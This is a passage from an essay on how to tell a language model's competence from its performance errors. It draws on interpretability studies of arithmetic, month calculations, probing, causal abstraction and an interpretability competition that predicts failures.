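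The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The original question was still in Gemma's context, so the model may have solved the problem again after the error. In that case, the result would show that Gemma didn't need that sentence, but not that the correct steps had no effect on the original answer. A small model trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also followed inserted errors less often in general. If it was checking its work, its resistance to errors is a sign of a good written procedure, because checking is part of the procedure.

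The second half also needs caution. Among the exam subjects, inserted errors led to wrong answers most often on "global facts", at 53.7%. Those questions mostly require recall, so Gemma may simply have adopted a confident false statement when its own answer was uncertain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a completed chain of reasoning mainly follows any answer written in it, and relies less on the calculations that lead there. If so, an inserted error will have more effect when it contains an answer, and the experiment will exaggerate how much the model depends on the reasoning.

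A step can also look useless because earlier steps already contain the same information. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes checking for this by altering the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. If the change affects the answer only when the earlier steps are also altered, the step is a backup that the model can use.

Even in models trained for reasoning, much of the text may come after the model has settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step in several families of these models. The models often moved from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning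 by up to 55% with very little loss of accuracy. The steps before that point may still have been necessary.

The competence could plausibly belong to the written reasoning, because its steps affect the answer on some problems. But the text isn't a reliable record of the whole procedure.

### The models studied and the models in use

Most of the mechanisms that researchers have described in detail come from small open models, or from even smaller networks trained for the purpose, and concern a single forward pass. The largest model in the studies described here is Llama3-70B, and its task was to repeat one of two words. The strongest systems of 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems, often after writing long chains of reasoning, and nobody has described their mechanisms in comparable detail. Most of them, like GPT-5.4, are closed to outside researchers.

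Some of the findings should still be relevant to these systems. If they are standard transformers, an intermediate result can still arrive too late in a single pass to be useful. But a network with many more layers may get around this problem by storing the same fact in several places, and a model can also get around it by writing out its intermediate results. Li and Webb's results are a reason to expect more general mechanisms in models trained on more varied data, though they say it is unclear how their findings apply to large models, which learn from mixed data and go through several kinds of training. Pan and colleagues likewise warn that most evidence for a sudden change from memorizing to multi-step reasoning comes from toy models.

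A system that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have memorized the solution, so its success is good evidence of competence, in the sense of succeeding under stated conditions. We can't tell from this success whether the system chooses steps by a general method, a very large collection of heuristics, or some of both. If the system then fails on a simple inference, its developer may be right that it has the ability and that something kept it from using it. At present, outsiders would have to judge that claim almost entirely from the system's behavior.

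## Telling a performance error from a limit of the competence

When a bookkeeper forgets a carry, we call it a performance error because she can state the rule and finds the mistake when she rechecks the column. A network that answers in a single forward pass does neither, so to call its wrong answer a performance error, we have to show that the mechanism for the task ran correctly on that input and that something else caused the wrong output. Finding the mechanism in the network isn't enough, because a mechanism that usually works may have failed this time.

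Suppose a model answers 85 when asked for 36 + 59, and a researcher patches its activations at successive layers to find out which result they carry. If they carry 95 after the layers that do the addition, and a later component then favors 85, the addition succeeded, and switching that component off should make the model answer 95. If the activations already carry 85 right after the addition layers, the addition itself failed.

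### Three causes outside the competence

Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can make a competent model fail: an added demand in the task, too little computation, and interference from another mechanism.

Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse when the order of the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lack a general competence for analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it comes from other parts, counting was a demand added to the analogy task. The puzzle scores can't settle this,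 because they don't show which components count letter positions and which find the analogy.

Experimenters can sometimes avoid that question by removing the demand. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

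Experimenters can also vary the amount of computation. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can run part of its network repeatedly before it answers. One test sentence concerns someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions the model favors "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favors the correct answer, "glow sticks". The prompt and the weights are the same throughout, so the early failure shows only that the model can't solve the problem in so few repetitions.

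Interference is harder to establish, because the mechanism that computes the correct result and the one that overrides it are both inside the network, and no change of prompt is guaranteed to separate them. The network can give the same wrong answers as one that never computed the correct result. A researcher has to find both mechanisms, show that the first produced the correct result on the input in question, and show that weakening the second restores the correct answer.

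Millière and Rathkopf's examples are small networks trained on modular addition, such as the one whose memorized answers interfered with its general method. The smaller Qwen3.5 may be a similar case in a pretrained model. It tended to answer "yes" to questions about the order of people in a line, but its scores also contained a weak signal about the order. Nobody has traced this tendency to particular components, though, and the signal was so weak that removing the tendency would probably leave many errors.

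### Twenty months after October

The best evidence that a mechanism can work correctly even when the model's answer is wrong comes from questions about months. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which month falls one to 24 months after each month of the year, 288 questions in all. It got about 100 wrong, and in all of those the starting month's number plus the interval came to more than 12. It answered 68.1% of questions correctly when this total was between 13 and 24, but only 30.8% when it was between 25 and 36. Twenty months after October is in the harder group, because October is month 10 and the total is 30. Subtracting 24 leaves 6, which is June.

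The researchers took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied the part of the activation that represents the result into the model's computation of an unrelated sum. In 63% of these interventions, the model output the correct total for the month question, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, it had added correctly and made its error when converting the total into a month.

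The patched model sometimes outputs a number exactly 100 too high, such as 130 instead of 30. Feucht and colleagues don't say whether the 63% includes these outputs, so the share that was exactly right may be lower. This matters little for the argument, because no total in the experiment exceeds 36 and 130 almost certainly stands for 30. In the remaining cases, either the model had the wrong total or the patch failed to transfer it.

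Another of their experiments makes it more likely that the fault comes after the addition. They patched in the other direction, from plain sums with totals up to 24 into month questions. The model nearly always gets such sums right, so the totals it received should have been correct. Its answers still became less accurate as the totals rose, and the errors closely matched those it makes on month questions without patching.

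Whether the wrong month is a performance error depends on which ability is being claimed for Llama-3.1-8B. The wrong month isn't evidence against the claim that the model can add 20 and 10 while answering a question about dates. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that the model can say which month comes twenty months after October, because that task includes converting 30 to June. The model may have a sound method for that conversion that something disrupts, or it may have no method that works reliably for numbers above 12.

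### Errors inside the bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute Llama3-8B's arithmetic to a bag of heuristics, considered two explanations for its wrong answers. Too few heuristics might apply to the problem, or enough might apply but give the right answer too little support. The second could happen because some neurons fail to respond when they should, or because the neurons' output favors the answer only weakly.

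To decide between these, they compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause. But the heuristic neurons' total boost to the right answer's score was slightly lower on those problems. They concluded that the bag of heuristics fails mainly by promoting the right answer too weakly.

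In the simplified example of 226 − 68, only the rule about the tens digit separated 158 from 168. If the neuron for that rule responds weakly, a small push toward 168 is enough to produce the wrong answer.

On this account, the cause of the error lies inside the competence by Millière and Rathkopf's test, because the rules that fell short also produce the model's right answers. The error is therefore not a performance error. We can't say that something else overruled a right answer from the bag, because the bag's answer is whatever its rules support most.

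The evidence for this account is thin, however, because the difference in support was slight and the comparison covers only support for the right answer. A model answers wrongly when another answer gets a higher score, so support for that answer matters just as much. If that support came from components outside the bag, the error would be interference after all.

### A noisy carry

Errors in longer sums raise a similar question about the carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each required adding three ten-digit numbers. This model writes one digit per token, and most of its mistakes were digits that were one too high or one too low. They propose that the model doesn't represent the carry as a whole number. Instead, it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down:

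Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the column just to the right of the digit the model is writing, r₂ is the total of the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For example, 151 + 273 + 174 = 598. The tens digits add up to 19 and the units to 8, so for the hundreds digit Φ is 1.98 and the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly too high and reaches 2, the model will write 6 instead of 5.

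Wen and colleagues assume that the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. The best fit to the model's errors gave σ ≈ 0.05. With that value, the chance of a wrong carry is practically zero when Φ is 1.51, about 2% when it is 1.90, and about 34% when it is 1.98. The actual error rates followed the curve fairly well, rising near whole numbers and falling between them.

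Like Chomsky's memory explanation for nested sentences, this explanation predicts which inputs will cause trouble, but a limit of the competence can be just as predictable. The "noise" here is only a number fitted to the errors, although the word suggests an outside disturbance like the bookkeeper's tiredness. Nobody has separately measured or removed such a disturbance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its attention too thinly over long inputs or represent quantities too imprecisely, and both would also affect its right answers.

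They also argue that the model often has the correct carry information and fails only when it chooses a digit. If so, many of the errors would be performance errors. To test this, they trained probes to read the column total and the carry from the last layer, combined the two readings, and replaced the model's digit when it differed from the result. They then repeated the test with one of the readings replaced by its true value.

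| Column total | Carry | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From probe | From probe | 42.3% | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| From probe | True value | 69.3% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| True value | From probe | 65.4% | 94.6% | 90.5% |

Wen and colleagues conclude from the last column that the carry is the main bottleneck. But for the digits the model got wrong, supplying the true carry helped only slightly more than supplying the true column total. If only the carry were wrong, supplying the true carry should have corrected nearly all of these digits, not 69.3%. The column totals, or the probe's readings of them, must also be wrong in many of these cases.

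Of the methods in the table, only the first relies entirely on information from the model, and it corrected fewer than half of the wrong digits. So the model had the correct information in some cases, but the experiment doesn't show that it did in most. Asking the model again corrected only 0.08% of the wrong digits, although this figure doesn't fit the overall accuracy reported for that method.

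The researchers also shifted activations in the last layer from the typical position for a carry of 1 toward the typical position for a carry of 2, and the digit changed from 4 to 5, as they expected. Errors near a boundary needed a smaller shift than securely right answers did. But the two positions differ in both the carry and the digit the model is about to write, so the shift may only have moved one digit toward the next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit that does the addition.

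For now, a noisy carry should count as a limit of the model's competence at adding long numbers. Working out the carry is part of that task, and their formula puts the noise in the estimate of the carry itself. The errors would count as performance errors only under a narrower claim, such as that the model can add the digits in a column.

Bolton and colleagues tested whether the same explanation works for multiplication. They asked Qwen3.5-2B to multiply every pair of two-digit numbers and plotted its errors against Φ. The errors didn't cluster near whole-number values of Φ, and the noisy-carry curve fitted worse than a flat line. Carries are larger in multiplication. Φ stays below 3 when adding three numbers, but it reaches 17 in 99 × 99 because the tens column contains 81 + 81 and receives a carry of 8. The model must also compute the products before adding them, so an error may occur before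 any carrying.

Accuracy still fell as problems required more carries, and in the two highest columns of the longest products, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. In the tens column, the wrong digits were nearly always odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even. The model evidently gets some properties of the correct digit without getting the digit itself, which is a partial success and not a sign of a hidden correct answer. Bolton and colleagues examined only outputs and propose patching and probes as the next step. There is no basis for calling these performance errors until someone finds the correct digit inside the network.

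### When failure is evidence of absence

Under all these verdicts, the person who excuses an error must provide the evidence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, put more of the burden on the critic. They examine the argument that a model with a given capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough, so failure at one such task should lower our confidence that the model has the capacity. They accept that this reasoning can be sound, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the capacity. For example, a model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word as three tokens and has no direct access to its letters, which they compare to a limit of perception.

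Suppose a competent model would fail a certain question 5% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. A failure then makes the odds of incompetence ten times higher. But if the question contains an added demand that would make the competent model fail 50% of the time too, a failure doesn't change the odds. Pointing to the added demand therefore removes the evidence against competence without providing any evidence for it, which anyone who says the model has the ability still needs.

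The same applies to Grzankowski and colleagues' comparison with human slips. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and a surgeon says, "that boy is my son". Models answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some still say so when the riddle is changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah. They are right that the mistake doesn't prove that a model can't reason. But it would be interference only if the model had also worked out a better answer and the familiar one displaced it. A model that had only the familiar answer would make the same mistake.

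Overmark (2025), in *Competence and performance revised*, raises a different objection, based on research on children. He argues that a factor that affects performance can also shape the competence as it develops. Psychologists often treat whatever hides a child's knowledge in an experiment as irrelevant to the knowledge itself, and he thinks this is sometimes wrong. His example is that how children work out what a speaker means affects their answers in experiments about other people's minds, and may also affect what they learn about minds. He separates factors that only affect performance during the test from those that change the competence as the child develops.

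Testing and training need the same separation for language models. The weights normally stay fixed during a test, so the format can only hide or reveal what the network already has. During training, the format can affect which mechanism forms. This may have happened in the small networks that learned multiplication when there were spaces between the digits but hardly learned it without them. A failure on unspaced digits could count as a performance error caused by the format only if the model had learned from spaced ones.

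### Drawing the boundary too narrowly

Someone defending a model's competence can excuse almost any error by redefining the underlying mechanism to exclude the step that failed. If this is done for every error, each model counts as competent at exactly the steps it got right. When Llama-3.1-8B gives the wrong month, the defender can say that it can add but can't convert totals. When Qwen3-4B gets a long sum wrong, the defender can say that it can add columns but can't carry. If the column is wrong too, the defender can say that perhaps it represented the digits correctly but failed to combine them.

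Theories of a capacity don't always make clear how much detail to include in its definition. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. If belief includes the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts them, a system without that discomfort has no beliefs, but on a very loose account even a chess computer has them. Arithmetic is easier, because the task determines the correct answer. A claim that a model can add ten-digit numbers therefore covers every step needed to reach the sum, including the carries.

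Settling the claim before looking at the errors therefore blocks the easiest version of the move. Millière and Rathkopf's test blocks another version, in which the defender keeps the claim but calls the faulty component a separate mechanism. Whatever component turns totals into months helps produce every right answer to a month question whose total is above 12. If it gives the wrong month for a total of 30, the defender can't treat it as an outside influence on the ability to answer month questions.

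The excuse also has to fit the pattern of the failures. Children under four usually fail the false-belief task, which asks them to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Psychologists who think that children understand beliefs from an early age have often blamed the task's demands on self-control and attention. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, shares their view of children's competence but rejects this excuse, because social and linguistic factors also affect when children pass. He proposes that children misinterpret what the experimenter is asking. The two excuses lead to different predictions about which children will fail, so replacing one with the other does not protect the claim of competence from every possible result.

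Experimenters can test those predictions by removing the alleged cause of the error. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) did this with true-belief tasks, where the person in the story isn't mistaken. Children who did well on false-belief tasks tended to do badly on these. When the researchers removed the task features they suspected of misleading the children, the pattern disappeared, which is strong evidence that the earlier failures were performance errors.

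The equivalent for a network is to remove the suspected cause of the error and let the model do the rest of the computation. If a component pushes a model's answer from 95 to 85, switching it off doesn't supply the right answer. Giving Qwen3-4B the true carry supplies part of the answer, so the improvement shows what the model was missing rather than something it already had. A program that turned Llama-3.1-8B's 30 into June would also be doing part of the task.

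The narrower claim, that the model can add small numbers, can still be true and worth making. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same few neurons for plain sums as for months, and it gets 97.2% of sums of numbers up to 100 right. That accuracy supports the claim independently of the month questions, and the 63% result suggests that the model often uses this ability even when it gets the month wrong. The wrong months still count against the claim that the model can work out dates.

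## Ways internal evidence misleads

Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B show that it often adds correctly before it names the wrong month. This is better evidence than a test score, but several recent studies show how people can misread internal evidence too.

### Readable but unused information

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) gave six language models pairs of sentences such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and asked which was better English. They also trained probes to tell the good sentences from the bad ones using the models' activations at the last token. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the prompted models 56.1%, where guessing gives 50%. He, Nie and colleagues treat the probes' score as a measure of competence and conclude that the models' competence exceeds their performance.

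The rest of the network may not use the information a probe reads. He and colleagues guarded against a related problem by training the same kind of probe on random vectors, one for each sentence, and lowering the score for any task on which that probe beat chance. This control detects probes that succeed without help from the network, but it can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Further training to follow instructions improved the models' answers about grammar while hardly changing the probes' scores. This is consistent with the information having been there before the extra training, but the models may have started using it for such questions only afterward.

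Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, set a stricter standard by counting a property toward competence only if changing it changes the model's answer. They gave two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, sentences with a missing word, such as "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". Each of their 14 tasks depended on one relation between words, here that a laser is a kind of device. They trained a probe for each relation, then shifted the activation slightly in the direction that most misled the probe. A competent model's predictions should change when they alter the relation a task depends on, and stay the same when they alter any of the other 13.

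BERT and RoBERTa had nearly the same accuracy (0.3099 and 0.3094), but their competence scores were 0.381 and 0.334. A model whose predictions changed every time would score 0.07. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ in what they rely on, though the difference here is modest. The probes read the final layer, after which the model only has to turn the activation into a word. The experiment therefore tests what influences the final choice of word and reveals little about how the models worked out the relation.

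Month arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows why the stricter standard matters. Language models arrange the months in a circle, and Feucht and colleagues found this circle at the position of the month's name, in layer after layer. But the model does the addition at the last position in the prompt, where they found no reliable circle with their probes until layers 22 to 25, although the result was available right after layer 18. The circle at the month's name therefore does not establish that the model gets from August to February by moving halfway around it.

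The missing circle alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most and could have overlooked a faint circle. Patching made the case much stronger by showing that the activation after layer 18 carries 14, the plain sum. The circle may still help with a later step, such as turning 14 into February, but nobody has tested that.

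### Similar codes, different computations

Even when a network does use a code, the code may not reveal the computation, as the clock and pizza networks showed.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They found the same cycles in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training text, and a list of frequencies can't do arithmetic. They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. The probe was right about 87% of the time for a transformer but no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's cycle of 10 was stronger.

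For example, suppose a network gives each number a position on a line, with even numbers averaging 0 and odd numbers averaging 1. A cutoff at 0.5 separates odd from even if every number lies within 0.1 of its group's average, but no cutoff works if the numbers in each group spread over hundreds of units. The averages differ by 1 in both cases, and Fu and colleagues prove that the strength of the cycle depends only on the averages.

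The cycles can come from number frequencies alone. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn at the usual frequencies, a transformer still developed the cycles, but the probes did no better than chance. So a chart of cycles is poor evidence that a model has learned any arithmetic. A probe can't show that the model uses the remainders it reads, so Fu and colleagues go too far in describing readable remainders as functional structure.

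The tokenizer also affects which codes a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, with numbers split into groups of three digits. In 123,456 + 654,789, the last group of the answer is the remainder when 456 + 789 is divided by 1,000, which is 245. The group before it is 123 + 654 plus the carry, or 778. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits have to work out such remainders, and they all learned vectors from which a probe could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

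When every number and answer fit in one token, the task didn't require remainders. In this setup, the vectors differed between training runs, and the probes stayed near chance. Yet one of these networks learned to add pairs it had never seen, so failing to find a code for remainders doesn't prove that a network can't add. The probes were applied only to the vectors for the number tokens, and the network may have computed what it needed in later layers.

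Networks trained on addition in base 15 instead of base 10 developed readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. If two models share cycles of 2, 5 and 10, that may simply be because both learned from numbers written in base 10. To find out whether they also add the same way, researchers have to interfere with the addition and compare the errors, as Zhong and colleagues did when they reduced the clock and pizza networks to a single circle.

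### Several explanations for one network

Interventions can also mislead, because more than one algorithm can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

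A program can compute XOR in several ways. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. Or it can check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check succeeds. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their network, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places. They also found many circuits that could compute XOR on their own, and several consistent interpretations of each circuit.

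XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation of how a model computes it has few chances to fail. Two-digit addition has thousands, which makes an accidental match less likely. But a large model has far more places where a match could occur, and nobody can list every possible explanation of its behavior. If the explanation that a model uses column addition passes every test, that is therefore evidence only against rival explanations that predict different results in the experiments performed. Before accepting the explanation, readers should ask which rivals the researchers considered and which intervention would distinguish them.

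Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If both algorithms give the right answer for every input, the network can compute XOR whichever one describes it. The choice between them matters more when someone wants to excuse an error, because they have to identify which step worked and which failed. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not always need to be unique, and that it may be enough if it lets researchers predict or control what a network does.

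### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any map is allowed, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers.

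The trick is easiest to see with column addition and the sum 36 + 59:

1. Each sum produces a different activation at the chosen layer, so the activation works like a serial number for the sum.
2. The map looks up that serial number in a list and writes down the values that column addition would have: a last digit of 5 and a carry of 1.
3. The researcher replaces the last digit with 3, taken from 21 + 42. Column addition now predicts 93.
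4. The map looks up this new combination and returns an activation that makes the later layers output 93.

The last step requires only that, for each possible answer, some activation at that layer leads to it. The network passes the test even though the map did the column addition.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this in practice by applying nonlinear maps to untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough map, the models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues note of this result that people had expected causal conditions to block such trivial matches.

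The usual reply is to restrict the map. A linear map can select and combine directions but can't look up each sum in a list, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to linear maps. The evidence about months in Llama-3.1-8B comes from linear maps with only eight directions. As they should have, those maps failed to recover the starting month after the model had done the addition, though an unrestricted map could still have recovered it from the same activation.

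Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Davies and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers used a linear method to remove grammatical information from BERT's early layers, and later layers often recovered it. Davies and colleagues think that BERT probably also encoded the information nonlinearly. Someone who searches only for linear codes could therefore conclude that a network lacks a variable it uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

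A partial solution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the map works just as well there, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so comparing the network with an untrained copy can be informative even when the score alone isn't. Testing the map on new inputs also helps, because it exposes a map that has memorized a list, though not one that has itself learned to do the task.

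### A narrow test and a general claim

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they say that the mechanism may not exist in others. They also say that they tested only questions that move forward in time, not ones such as "what month is 4 months before July?" A summary such as "language models use base-10 arithmetic to reason about dates" would omit both limits.

The best way to test the broader claim is to predict how the model will do on questions that weren't used to find the mechanism. If Llama-3.1-8B also subtracts plain numbers, four months before July should be easy, because 7 − 4 is 3, which is March. Four months before February gives −2, which the model would have to convert to October. It should make more mistakes on such questions, just as it does when a total is above 12. If it did equally well on both kinds, that would be evidence against the broader claim.

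In *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of prediction on several tasks, including manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They identified internal variables that the model relied on and used them to predict whether its answers would be correct. One method intervened on the model to check whether those variables still played their causal role on a given input, and another made the prediction from the variables' values. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they outperformed methods based on features with no known causal role. This is a practical reason to prefer information that a model uses over information that a probe can read but the model may not use.

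In *Can interpretation predict behavior on unseen data?*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on an artificial classification task. When tested on new kinds of input, different networks followed different rules, some of them hierarchical. With brackets, for instance, a hierarchical rule checks that each closing bracket matches the latest one still open, whereas a simpler rule just counts them. Networks whose attention formed hierarchical patterns on familiar inputs usually followed a hierarchical rule on new ones, even when ablation showed that the rule didn't depend on those patterns.

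An internal pattern can predict behavior without causing it, much as a falling barometer predicts rain. Testing an explanation on unseen inputs is the strongest check on how widely it holds, because a wrong explanation can easily fit the cases it was based on. Showing that a particular mechanism causes the behavior still requires an intervention.

### A competition to predict failures

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that applies the same test to much stronger models. It starts from olympiad-level math problems that a model has solved. Entrants predict whether the model will still succeed after a certain kind of change to the problem, such as new names, irrelevant facts or typing errors. The model counts as fragile if it fails on most of the changed versions, and the organizers leave out unclear cases. The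 final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, for about 240 cases.

The organizers have published examples of large drops in accuracy, including these:

| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Made unsolvable | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Edited by an expert to mislead | 70% | 20% |
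| Gemini-3.1 Pro | Typing errors added | 60% | 30% |

The percentages are all multiples of ten. If each comes from ten attempts, Gemini's drop from six correct answers to three could easily be due to chance. The organizers also chose these examples to show that the changes can work. The unsolvable version requires a different ability, since the model has to notice that something is missing. A model could fail at that and still have a sound method for the original problem.

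Two simple methods show how hard the task is. On a sample of cases from one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token of the problem predicted robustness with 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its reasoning reached 69% (±10 points). The more accurate method identifies no mechanism, and the rules allow entrants to rely entirely on signals like confidence.

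The organizers plan to publish the final ranking on December 1, 2026. If entries that identify mechanisms beat those based on confidence by a clear margin, that would be the first good evidence that internal explanations can predict failures on problems this hard. If the confidence-based entries win, the competition will provide a useful warning of when a model is likely to fail, but no explanation of why it fails.
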